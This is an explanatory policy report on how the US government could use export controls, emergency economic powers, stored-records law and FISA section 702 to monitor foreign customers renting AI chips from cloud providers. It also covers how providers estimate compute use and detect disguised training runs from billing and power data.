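# Using cloud access controls to let governments monitor AI compute use

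## Renting AI chips through the cloud, and the argument for monitoring it

Companies train and run large AI models on specialized chips in data centers, often using thousands at once. A company that needs this computing power, or compute, can buy the chips or rent access to them over the internet from a cloud provider, a firm that owns or operates data centers. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to China, but Chinese companies that could not buy these chips have often been able to rent them.

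Some analysts want to close that channel. Others would keep it open, provided the computing happens where the US government can learn who is doing it and how much, and can have it stopped. Most of the debate is American and concerns China, but any government with large data centers on its territory could use the same reasoning.

Compute attracts interest because it is physical. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects made by a few firms. A government can find large clusters of chips, count them and deny people access to them. But renting lets people use chips they don't possess, and most of the legal problems arise from this.

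### What the customer rents

When a customer rents AI chips through the cloud, the chips stay where they are. The provider houses and powers them and decides which machines serve which customer. The customer can log in from anywhere in the world, upload data and code, run the code on the chips and download the result, which may be a finished AI model. The provider bills for the chips and hours used, and when the contract ends it gives the same chips to another customer. Small jobs can go through without anyone at the provider talking to the customer, but this is unlikely for large ones. Heim and Egan (2023) noted in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, that a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate for them.

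How much the customer controls depends on the kind of service. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides the standard terms, and lawmakers still borrow from it.

- Infrastructure as a service (IaaS): the customer rents raw processing, storage and networking, and runs any software on it, including the operating system. An AI developer at this level brings its own training code.
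- Platform as a service (PaaS): the provider runs the operating system and supplies programming tools, and the customer adds its own application. For AI this can mean a managed training service, where the provider's software handles the machines and the developer brings the data and the model.
- Software as a service (SaaS): the customer uses the provider's finished application. Someone who types questions into a commercial chatbot is using AI chips in this way, with no control over the machines and very little over the program.

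A developer can train a model on rented servers (IaaS) or on a managed platform. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, its brief on a bill before Congress, that the Senate text covers only IaaS, so a company that the government barred from renting servers could train the same model on a managed platform.

Mell and Grance also observe that cloud customers generally do not know exactly where the machines they use are, though they may be able to choose a country, a state or a particular data center. Location is a minor detail for most customers, but it becomes central when a government's powers depend on where the data center is.

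### Units of compute

Units of compute measure either the work that chips have done or their capacity to do it. The size of a training run is measured by work, as the number of arithmetic operations it uses, called floating-point operations (FLOP).

Analysts most often use the Nvidia H100 as their reference chip. Nvidia (2023) lists its peak speed in the common 16-bit number format as 1,979 trillion operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data; without it the peak is half as high, about 990 trillion. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, and Heim and Egan assume 40 percent of it. At that rate a single H100 would need some 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold that a US executive order set for large models in October 2023. To finish in 60 days, a developer would need at least 48,000 H100s, and renting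 them at the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan used would cost at least $350 million.

Export officials have to rate a chip before anyone has trained anything on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls on commercial technology, uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). As the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, times the bit length of the numbers. A multiply-accumulate step is one multiplication and one addition, hence the "twice". With rates in trillions per second, the sum for an H100 is:

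989.5 × 16 = 15,832

TPP includes bit length to make number formats comparable. The H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but the 8-bit numbers are half as long, so its TPP is the same.

To add up compute across different kinds of chip, analysts convert to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. By TPP, Nvidia's newer B200 (36,000) counts as about 2.3 H100s and the B300 (54,000) as about 3.4. The conversion is rough. For example, TPP ignores memory, so the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory, has the same TPP as the H100 (15,832). Analysts who use different measures can get different totals for the same data center.

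### Why export law covered the chip and left out the service

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern "items", which are physical goods, software and technology (technical know-how). Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2025) defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", along with some special cases. One is the "deemed export", in which someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. The regulations still apply to an item abroad when it moves between foreign countries or changes hands within one.

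A chip shipped to Shanghai therefore counts as an export, but a chip in a Virginia data center does not, no matter who uses it remotely. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, wrote in a 2023 analysis that even a Virginia data center owned by Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, could buy the restricted chips, because they would not physically go to China.

BIS considered cloud computing long before AI chips became a concern. In October 2008 a company asked whether selling computing capacity over the internet fell under the EAR. BIS (2009) answered in an advisory opinion that it did not, since the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. It was also not the exporter if a foreign customer took the results of its computing home, because the main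 benefit went to the customer.

Even with the exemption, a provider that sent the customer controlled software, or manuals or technical help that were not public, would be exporting those items. U.S. persons also needed a license for any service they knew would directly assist chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, or missile work in certain countries. Treasury sanctions applied separately. BIS added that different facts could lead to different obligations, and one of the facts in the request was that the provider could not see what application the customer was running.

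Two more opinions extended the reasoning. One, "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" (BIS, *Advisory Opinions*), was issued in January 2011 and concerned the provider's staff. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) summarized it as saying that a provider that is not the exporter of its customers' data needs no deemed-export license for the foreign technicians who maintain its servers. Another firm, Nixon Peabody (2011), noted that this left the cloud user, rather than the provider, responsible for compliance.

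The third, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), dealt with foreign customers who send data to a program on an American server and get processed data back. They never download the program, so BIS found no export of software, though it said there might be an export of technology.

That was the accepted interpretation for years, but the BIS remote-access rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 departs from it for AI chips in foreign data centers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this a significant exception to the 2009 guidance.

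### Three routes to the same compute

The law treats items and services differently, so a foreign company that wants the computing power of, say, a thousand H100s can get it through three legally different transactions.

| Route | Where the chips are | What US export rules reach | What Washington can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | The customer's own data center | The sale and shipment | Punish violations; it cannot switch the chips off |
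| Renting in a third country | A data center outside both the United States and the customer's country | The shipment to that country and, since November 2026, some of the renting | Put pressure on chip suppliers and the foreign operator |
| Renting in the United States | An American data center | Very little, since no chip is exported | Use whatever powers it has over a business on its own soil |

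The 2022 controls set out to block chip purchases, but they have since loosened a little. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) moved applications to sell H200-class chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Heim and Egan argue that after a licensed sale, the government has no direct control over where the chips go next or what their owner does with them, and that chips that raise no concern in small numbers can end up together in one large cluster.

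Third-country renting is the best documented of the three. In the Carnegie Endowment article *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) cites INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that accessed about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia. IAPS cites reports that Chinese remote access of all kinds amounts to 670,000 H100-equivalents, which would raise China's total AI compute by about 60 percent.

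Much less is known about renting inside the United States. Tan thinks it probably happens. The National Law Review notes that the November 2026 rule does not cover it, because a chip installed in an American data center has never been exported. Proponents of domestic monitoring would keep this route open, and even prefer it.

### The argument in five premises

*The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (Foreign Policy, 2023) made an early version of the argument. It said chip controls were both too broad and too easy to get around, because they hit every buyer in China, including harmless commercial ones, while a determined buyer could smuggle chips or legally use the cloud. Two months later, Heim and Egan turned the idea into a regulatory proposal. Cloud providers would run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns it, on anyone renting compute above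 a high threshold. The government would deny that much compute to organizations on its export blacklist, the Entity List, and would not restrict other customers until it had a reason to widen the ban.

RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) added that renting gives more leverage than selling. A buyer replaces its chips every three or four years, while a renter has to come back for each renewal, which is a chance to negotiate.

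These proposals are mostly about American providers, which also run data centers abroad. Focusing on American territory rather than on American companies therefore needs a further reason. Tan suggests that the US government has more legal and practical ability to collect intelligence inside its own borders. The argument below includes this reason and some other steps that proponents tend to leave unstated.

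1. A government has legal power over compute in its territory.
2. Cloud providers can observe something useful about how customers use that compute.
3. Reporting duties bring this information to the government.
4. The workloads of interest stay on domestic cloud, that is, in data centers in the government's own territory.
5. What the government learns, together with its power to cut access off, outweighs the capability that it lets the customer have.

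If all five hold, the government is better off keeping foreign AI work on domestic cloud services and monitoring it than banning the work or letting it go elsewhere.

Premise 1 concerns a government's power to make the provider hand over records, check its customers, or stop a service. Ordinary export controls give a government little of this power. The BIS opinions put the service outside the EAR, and if the chip never left the country, there is no export of the chip to control. A government that bases its authority on territory therefore needs some other body of law, and premise 1 is the claim that such law exists or that a legislature could pass it.

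Whether premise 2 holds depends on what "useful" means. Heim and Egan point out that to bill a customer, a provider has to know how many chips of what type the customer used and for how long. From this, the provider can calculate the most computation the customer could have done. They think this is enough to identify very large training runs, which few companies can afford, without anyone reading the customer's code or data. Determining what a model is for is harder, and they concede that a provider would struggle to verify what a customer says about its purpose.

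Premises 2 and 3 are separate because a provider can know a great deal that officials don't. Under the 2009 opinion, providers did not even have to ask where their customers came from. Heim and Egan propose two flows of information to fill the gap. One would identify customers above the threshold. The other would tell the Commerce Department every six months how much compute in total providers had contracted to each region of the world, which would also reveal a sudden rise in smaller rentals from one country.

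Premise 4 concerns customers rather than governments or providers. It requires that the workloads of interest, such as training a very capable model or computing for a military laboratory, run on domestic cloud and stay there after the customer learns that someone is measuring its compute use. But customers can leave, and Heim and Egan expected some to look for less regulated countries, so they wanted other governments to adopt matching checks.

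Premise 5 requires weighing the information, the leverage and the option of stopping the service against the compute itself and whatever the customer makes with it, and the two sides are hard to measure in the same units. A provider can end a contract at any moment, but a developer that has finished its 60-day run and downloaded the model keeps it. Tan reports the restrictionists' core objection that a government contradicts itself if it bans the sale of a chip but permits the rental of its computing power. Heim and Egan's answer in 2023 rested partly on the judgment that the models existing then had not shown risks serious enough to justify strong restrictions, and that American developers would probably reach the next generation first, which would give Washington time to shut off access before a foreign customer caught up.

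## What "domestic" means, and what legal powers come with it

A government has some power over a building on its own soil. The police can enter a data center in Virginia with a warrant, and a county can refuse it a building permit. Premise 1 requires more than this. The law that makes providers hand over information has to work better for machines in Virginia than for machines in Singapore. Otherwise, their location doesn't matter for this purpose.

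### Three senses of "domestic"

A cloud service can be domestic because the data center is in the country, because the provider has its headquarters there, or because the customer is based there. People who refer to "American cloud" tend not to distinguish between location and headquarters. The distinction doesn't matter when an American company rents out machines in Ohio, but in some cases a service is domestic in one sense and foreign in another.

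| Case | Data center | Provider | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US provider rents out chips in Singapore | Foreign | Domestic | Say, a Chinese company |
| A Chinese provider rents out chips in Virginia | Domestic | Foreign | Say, a Chinese company |
| A Chinese company rents from a US provider inside the United States | Domestic | Domestic | Foreign |
| A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company does the same | Domestic | Domestic | Foreign, but Chinese only through its owner |

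The argument for domestic cloud depends on where the data center is, so a Chinese-run data center in Virginia counts as domestic and an American-run one in Singapore does not, although most US officials would presumably rather deal with the American company.

Laws also differ in how they define the customer's nationality. The November 2026 BIS rule on remote access, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), goes by where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so the Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) goes by where a company is incorporated. A Delaware corporation wholly owned by an ultimate parent headquartered in China is therefore Chinese under the BIS rule but a "United States person" under FISA, unless a foreign government openly controls it.

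Four bodies of US law could give Washington a hold on cloud compute:

| Power | What it reaches | What it depends on | Information it yields | Use in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Chips that have left the country, and some services by "U.S. persons" | The chip being abroad, or the provider being a U.S. person | Some standing reports, about exported chips | Extensive abroad, narrow at home |
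| Emergency economic powers | Dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | US jurisdiction over the provider or the property | Standing reports, if the executive orders them | Basis for proposed customer-identification rules |
| Stored Communications Act and CLOUD Act | Records and data that a provider controls | US jurisdiction over the provider | Answers to single demands | Routine in criminal cases |
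| FISA section 702 | Foreigners outside the United States | The target's nationality and location, and a provider that Washington can compel | Continuing collection, on chosen targets only | Expired, but running until March 2027 |

### Why BIS has little power over chips in Virginia

BIS's November 2026 rule does not cover data centers in the United States, although its background section refers to data centers "wherever located". The rule applies when someone exports a chip, reexports it or makes a "transfer (in-country)", which the regulations define as a change within a foreign country, as the National Law Review points out. A chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to Virginia is an import, so the rule does not apply to it.

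The same definition gives BIS more power over chips abroad than over chips in the United States. BIS treats a change in what a chip abroad is used for as a transfer, even if nobody moves the chip. Under this reading, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign operator with lawfully installed chips may need new authorization when it begins renting enough of their capacity to a Chinese company. Renting the same capacity to that company from Virginia would not be a transfer, because the definition covers only changes within a foreign country.

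One part of export law does apply at home, because BIS can forbid "U.S. persons" to support certain activities even if they export nothing. U.S. persons include American companies and anyone located in the United States. According to CSET, these controls already cover cloud services for weapons of mass destruction programs and for foreign military intelligence services. In December 2022 Congress gave BIS authority over support for foreign military, security and intelligence services in general, but BIS had not yet used that authority when CSET wrote in 2023. CSET thought BIS could arguably go further and bar U.S. persons from giving any user in China access to advanced chips.

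However, a provider breaks these controls only if it knows whom it is helping, and the 2009 advisory opinion left it free not to ask. BIS would have to discover the violation afterwards and then prove that the provider knew. The government can use this kind of ban to punish a careless provider, but not to find out who is renting compute.

Congress could give BIS the missing power by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access, including access to chips inside the United States. The House has passed the bill, but the Senate has not. WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass it, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute, and then issued its rule for foreign data centers without one. If BIS's authority is uncertain for exported chips, it would be even harder to apply the existing statute to chips that never left the country.

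### Emergency economic powers

The broadest existing power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the statute behind most US sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The executive can then investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Treasury's sanctions regulations count contracts and services as property, so a foreign company's rental of chips falls well within this power.

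IEEPA also lets the president require any person to keep "a full record" of such dealings and to report on them before, during or after they take place. Commerce could use this power to make providers file a monthly report on every foreign customer above some level of compute, without any suspicion of wrongdoing or a judge's approval. Monitoring needs this kind of ongoing reporting, and the executive orders and proposed rules on customer identification are based on IEEPA.

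The statute applies to persons and property "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". It covers American providers because of their nationality, wherever their machines are, although a foreign subsidiary that is a separate legal company is a harder case. It also covers a Chinese provider's machines in Virginia, because they are in the United States.

IEEPA has weaknesses as a legal basis for these controls. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and a new president can revoke the orders that rest on it. Congress also exempted the import and export of "information or informational materials" from the president's IEEPA powers. Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A customer barred from downloading its own trained model could try the same argument. A reporting duty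 looks safer because it doesn't stop anyone from sending information.

The Constitution probably allows such a duty as well. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that make banks keep records of their customers' transactions and report some of them to the Treasury, which is roughly what proponents want from cloud providers. It is less certain that the Constitution allows inspections on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a case about hotel guest registers, the Court held that a business must have a chance to have a neutral party review the demand before it faces a penalty for refusing.

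### Warrants, subpoenas and the CLOUD Act

Investigators who want one customer's data normally use the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It covers "remote computing service", meaning computer storage or processing offered to the public, and renting out chips is a form of that. What investigators have to show depends on what they want:

- A subpoena is enough for the customer's name and address, connection times, network addresses and means of payment.
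- Other records, such as logs of how many machines the customer used, take a court order. The government must offer specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation.
- For stored content, prosecutors in practice get a warrant, which requires probable cause. The Act's wording includes material created by processing what the customer sent, so it would seem to cover a model trained on rented chips.

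All of this assumes a criminal investigation. Training a large model is not a crime, so prosecutors have no basis for investigating a Chinese company that rents compute lawfully. The Act also doesn't require providers to record anything. Investigators can make a provider preserve data it already holds, but they can't get data it never kept. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community, reports that when a grand jury subpoenaed the messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal could supply only an account's creation time and last connection date.

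The Stored Communications Act also restricts monitoring. A provider that serves the public may not voluntarily give customer records to the government, except in a few cases, such as emergencies or when the customer consents. An American cloud company that chose to send the government a monthly list of its Chinese customers would probably be breaking the law. Whether an IEEPA rule could order the company to send that list despite the Act is debatable. Congress could settle this by statute, or providers could write customer consent into their contracts. Heim and Egan's half-yearly totals of compute by region would largely avoid the problem because they don't name customers.

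In 2013 federal prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to produce them, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the Stored Communications Act did not reach data abroad. Congress changed this in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act. A provider must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", including customer records, whether the data is inside or outside the United States. A foreign company that does enough business in the United States can also fall under an American court's jurisdiction.

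### Foreign-intelligence collection under section 702

Tan argues that Chinese use of American cloud services may let US intelligence agencies see what Chinese AI developers are doing, and cites FISA as the authority. The relevant part is section 702, which requires neither suspicion of a crime nor a separate court order for each target. Under the procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that sets out how the government will choose its targets and handle what it collects. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can approve the certification for up to a year. The government can then direct providers to help it collect foreign intelligence on non-Americans it reasonably believes to be abroad.

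Agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets under section 702 in 2025, according to the anoni.net article. They identify targets by details such as phone numbers and email addresses. Collection on a target continues for as long as the certification lasts, so it yields more than a single subpoena would. But it covers only targets an agency has already chosen, so it would not alert anyone to an unknown company renting 50,000 chips.

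It is also unclear how much the agencies could learn about computing, as opposed to the calls, emails and messages that the public debate concerns. The anoni.net article cites an Apple transparency report that lists stored content, subscriber information and connection records among the things a FISA court order can require. Billing data for rented chips would be a similar record, but there is little public evidence on whether agencies ask for it.

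The companies that must help are "electronic communication service providers". The U.S. Code's *Protection of Persons Assisting the Government*, in a neighboring part of FISA that is still in force, lists them. The list includes phone companies, remote computing services, and their subsidiaries and affiliates, regardless of nationality. It therefore covered ordinary cloud providers well before 2024.

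A company contested a directive in court. The blog emptywheel (2023) quotes the appeals ruling, which held that the definition applies service by service, so a company can be a covered provider for one thing it sells and not for another. Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the list to include any other service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, while exempting places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. The Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for the type of provider in the court case. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the type is classified but that many people believe it is data centers for cloud computing.

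For AI compute, the wider definition matters most for companies that house machines without selling computing to the public, such as a landlord that supplies space and power for other firms' servers, or an operator that runs a whole data center for a single tenant. Before 2024, either might have argued that it was not a remote computing service. That argument is much harder to make now, at least if the Justice Department had this type of provider in mind.

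Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but collection under it has not stopped. Existing authorizations and directives remain in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, says the court's latest approval came on March 17, 2026, which keeps collection lawful until March 2027. Yahoo tested a similar arrangement in 2008 when it refused a directive after an earlier statute had lapsed, and the court ordered it to comply. In November 2026 the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026).

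Renewal is uncertain. The House voted 235 to 191 in April to extend the law to 2029, but in June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill. By November 18 negotiators had not settled whether to put an extension into the annual defense bill. Much of the dispute is over whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. Such a requirement would not affect a Chinese customer.

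Without renewal, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target once the current approval ran out. To get one, it would have to show probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or an agent of one. It could probably show that for a Chinese military laboratory, but doing so for a private start-up training a commercial model would be much harder.

### The four cases

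The US government has the most legal powers over the American provider in Singapore. The chips were exported from the United States, so BIS still has jurisdiction over them. Singapore is one of five countries for which advanced chips now need a license, although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for recipients with US headquarters. To use the exclusion, the supplier must send reports to BIS, which WilmerHale describes as monthly and detailed. The reports cover the hardware rather than the people renting it, but they give BIS regular information about chips in Singapore that the rule does not require for chips in Virginia. The separate control on renting to Chinese companies has no exception for American operators.

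The CLOUD Act covers the provider's customer records in Singapore as well. The provider's legal structure can also matter, because a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary is not a "U.S. person" under the export rules, although its American employees are. Singapore also has its own laws, and its government may object to U.S. orders.

The US government would find it easier to shut down the Chinese provider's service in Virginia than to monitor it. A May 2019 executive order, issued under IEEPA, lets the Commerce Department block technology dealings with suppliers that a foreign adversary controls, and Commerce used it in 2024 to ban the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. American courts can serve the data center with warrants and subpoenas, and the section 702 definition has no exemption for Chinese owners. But section 702 directives are secret, and using one here would require the government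 to reveal its target to a company whose parent answers to the Chinese government.

Export controls are little help in this case. CSET thought a U.S. persons control would probably work only if the sales team was in the United States or if American staff knew who was using the chips, and it thought staff were unlikely to know. It also thought Chinese customers seeking compute abroad might prefer Chinese-owned data centers, because these are the most likely to stay under Chinese law. The government can compel this provider because of its location, but monitoring also requires a provider that can be trusted to keep a secret.

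Proponents have in mind a Chinese company that rents computing inside the United States from an American provider. IEEPA and section 702 are both well suited to this case, but the company could limit the use of section 702 without moving any of its computing. If it rented through a Delaware subsidiary, the government could not target the subsidiary under section 702, because the subsidiary would be a United States person. Nor could the government target engineers the company sent to work in California, because section 702 excludes anyone known to be inside the United States. IEEPA would probably still apply, since the Chinese parent keeps an interest in the contract.

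Renting through a Singapore subsidiary changes very little in law, because a Singapore company is just as foreign as a Chinese one under IEEPA and section 702. But the subsidiary is harder to recognize, because the provider's account records show a company in Singapore, and someone has to trace its ownership to find the Chinese parent. BIS now expects companies selling chips to foreign data centers to obtain evidence that the data center has checked who directly or indirectly owns its customers, but this does not apply to data centers in the United States. Commerce could use IEEPA to require providers to report on all foreign customers. That would cover the subsidiary without anyone having to identify its owner, but providers would also have to report on many irrelevant companies.

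### How much location adds

Suppose a Chinese company moves its work from an American provider's machines in Singapore to the same provider's machines in Virginia. In both places, the US government can get the customer's records and could use IEEPA to require reports on the customer. After the move, it has less power to forbid the rental, because BIS's licensing rules no longer apply. But it no longer has to deal with a second government that might block an order, and federal agents can seize the servers if the provider refuses to cooperate. These advantages matter mainly when something has gone wrong, since routine reporting depends mostly on the provider's nationality.

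The move matters far more if the company was previously renting from a Singaporean provider. Unless that provider did enough business in the United States to fall under American jurisdiction, Washington could reach it only through the chips, by licensing them or pressuring suppliers. Once the work is in Virginia, Washington can demand records, impose reporting duties and compel help with surveillance. For governments without large cloud companies of their own, legal power over compute depends almost entirely on where the data center is. Malaysia, for example, hosts many foreign-run data centers but has no company like Amazon or Microsoft whose machines abroad it could reach through a head office at home.

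## What a cloud provider can observe about an AI workload

Cloud providers know how much compute each customer rents, because they bill for it, and they can usually tell a large training run from other work. They ordinarily can't tell what the model is for. Providers can therefore observe only some of what a government might want to know.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which draws on six interviews with commercial providers and on the privacy policies of large and small ones. They argue that a provider can work out what type of job a customer is running, and how much compute it uses, without reading the customer's code or data, mostly from information the provider already collects.

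### Four layers of information

| Layer | Examples | What it reveals | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment data | Names, addresses, bank details, login times, network addresses | Who the customer claims to be | Yes, much of it |
| Chip-hours billed | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Technical signals | Network traffic, power draw, how busy the chips are | The type of job, and a closer estimate of its compute | Partly, usually by making the job slower |
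| Content | Code, training data, model settings | What the model is learning to do | Providers don't normally see it |

Account data is easy to fake because customers supply most of it. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers borrow "enhanced due diligence" from banks, which may commission an intelligence report on a risky customer and its ultimate owners. This is a lot of work, but few customers rent enough compute to warrant it.

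The provider produces the billing data itself. It meters chip-hours and the amount of data that enters and leaves the data center. Heavy traffic to another data center during a job can be a clue that machines elsewhere are working on the same job.

Providers collect technical measurements to keep their machines running and to tune their services. All of them track power use and network traffic, and some also record how heavily each chip's cores and memory are used. These detailed readings are more sensitive than billing records because they could reveal something about the customer's data.

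As for content, providers promise not to look at it unless they have to maintain the system or the law compels them.

A monitoring rule would have to specify which of these readings providers must store, as well as what they must report, because investigators can't get data that a provider never kept.

### Calculating the compute

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much compute a customer has used. The basic calculation is:

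operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the job actually achieves. An H100's peak is about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, or roughly 10^15, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. At 40 percent utilization, 1,000 H100s running for 90 days therefore perform:

1,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^24 operations

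Reaching 10^26 operations in the same time takes about 32,500 chips.

The provider knows the type and number of chips and the time exactly. The bill doesn't show the utilization or the number format, and both make a large difference to how many H100s a customer needs for 10^26 operations in 90 days:

| Utilization | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43,300 | 21,700 |
| 40% | 32,500 | 16,200 |
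| 50% | 26,000 | 13,000 |
| 100% | 13,000 | 6,500 |

Heim and colleagues write that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent utilization, but that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time. At the same utilization, about 38,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days.

From the bill alone, a provider can calculate the most computation a customer could have done by assuming full utilization and 8-bit numbers. Leaving sparsity aside, a customer who rented fewer than 6,500 H100s for 90 days can't have reached 10^26 operations. If the customer rented more, the bill shows only that such a run was possible. The customer may instead have trained twenty smaller models, run a chatbot or left half the chips idle.

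A provider can use measurements to narrow its estimate of how much computation a workload performs. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they execute, and the provider can also estimate computation from memory traffic. Power draw is a less direct measure, because it doesn't rise in proportion to computation and the provider has to calibrate it for each type of chip. Even a perfect count of operations doesn't show whether they were all used for one model.

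Heim and colleagues therefore propose that customers declare what they are doing and that providers check the declaration against the records. A common rule of thumb makes this possible. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the rule, which says that training takes about six operations per model parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, needs about 10^26 operations, or about 90 days of work for 32,500 H100s. If a customer used that much compute but declared a model a tenth of that size, trained on the same data, it would have to explain what the other 90 percent of the compute was for.

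### Telling training from inference

Training adjusts a model's parameters using large amounts of data, while inference runs the finished model to get answers. Both use the same chips, but in different patterns, and Heim and Egan list several signs a provider could look for.

A large training run needs thousands of chips in a single cluster with very fast connections. The chips perform the same operations at the same time and exchange updates at regular intervals, but the cluster exchanges little data with the outside world. An inference service, such as a chatbot, can instead run copies of the model in several data centers. It constantly sends small replies to many addresses, and its activity may dip at night when its users are asleep.

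Heim and colleagues think the size of an order is a strong hint about its purpose. Someone who asks for tens of thousands of chips on a fast network probably intends to train a large model. The provider would ask such a customer what the chips are for, check the answer by running an automatic classifier on the technical signals, and investigate further if the result was inconclusive. Cloud companies already do something similar on a smaller scale. For example, Heim and Egan note that Amazon's cloud service detects cryptocurrency mining, which its terms restrict.

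The evidence on classifiers was limited when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024. Researchers at MIT had published data on more than 3,000 jobs, and classifiers trained on it could distinguish ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that classifiers would be as accurate in commercial data centers, where jobs are more varied. They also thought a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to the government.

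Newer studies have directly tested whether training can be distinguished from other work, including when customers try to hide what they are doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a meter on the power supply of an entire data center.

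| Study | Measurement | Data | Main result | Result against disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in readings, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% on the hardest disguises, when new to the classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power draw, 10 million times a second | 930 five-second recordings from one H200 | 97% accuracy | At least 99% for three disguises and 48–88% for a fourth, each new to the classifier |
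| Kimpson and colleagues | Power draw of a whole facility, 20 times a second | Simulation only | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs caught within a day |

The classifiers work because training has physical effects that are hard to avoid. Rahman and Tajdari explain that a model in training first processes its data as it would in inference, then works backward to find out how each parameter should change. The backward step takes about twice as much computation as the first step, so training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference. Training then updates the parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp found this step the easiest to recognize because the chip is moving data in and out of memory and its power draw briefly drops. In a large cluster, all the chips go through this cycle together about once a second, so the whole building's power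 draw rises and falls. Kimpson and colleagues' method follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down.

Rahman and Tajdari tested a classifier against an evader over five rounds. In each round, they invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. The classifier caught every disguise it had been trained on and averaged 92.2 percent on those it had not. The lowest figures come from the last round, in which the evader could study the inner workings of the previous classifier.

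The extra time and compute that a disguise requires matter as much as the detection rates. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. Kimpson and colleagues' most effective disguise didn't slow the machines down, but in small-scale training the model learned less from each operation, so it needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same quality. If this holds for large runs, a customer hiding a $350 million run would have to spend at least $325 million more. The extra chip-hours would appear on the bill, so disguising the type of job would make its size easier to notice.

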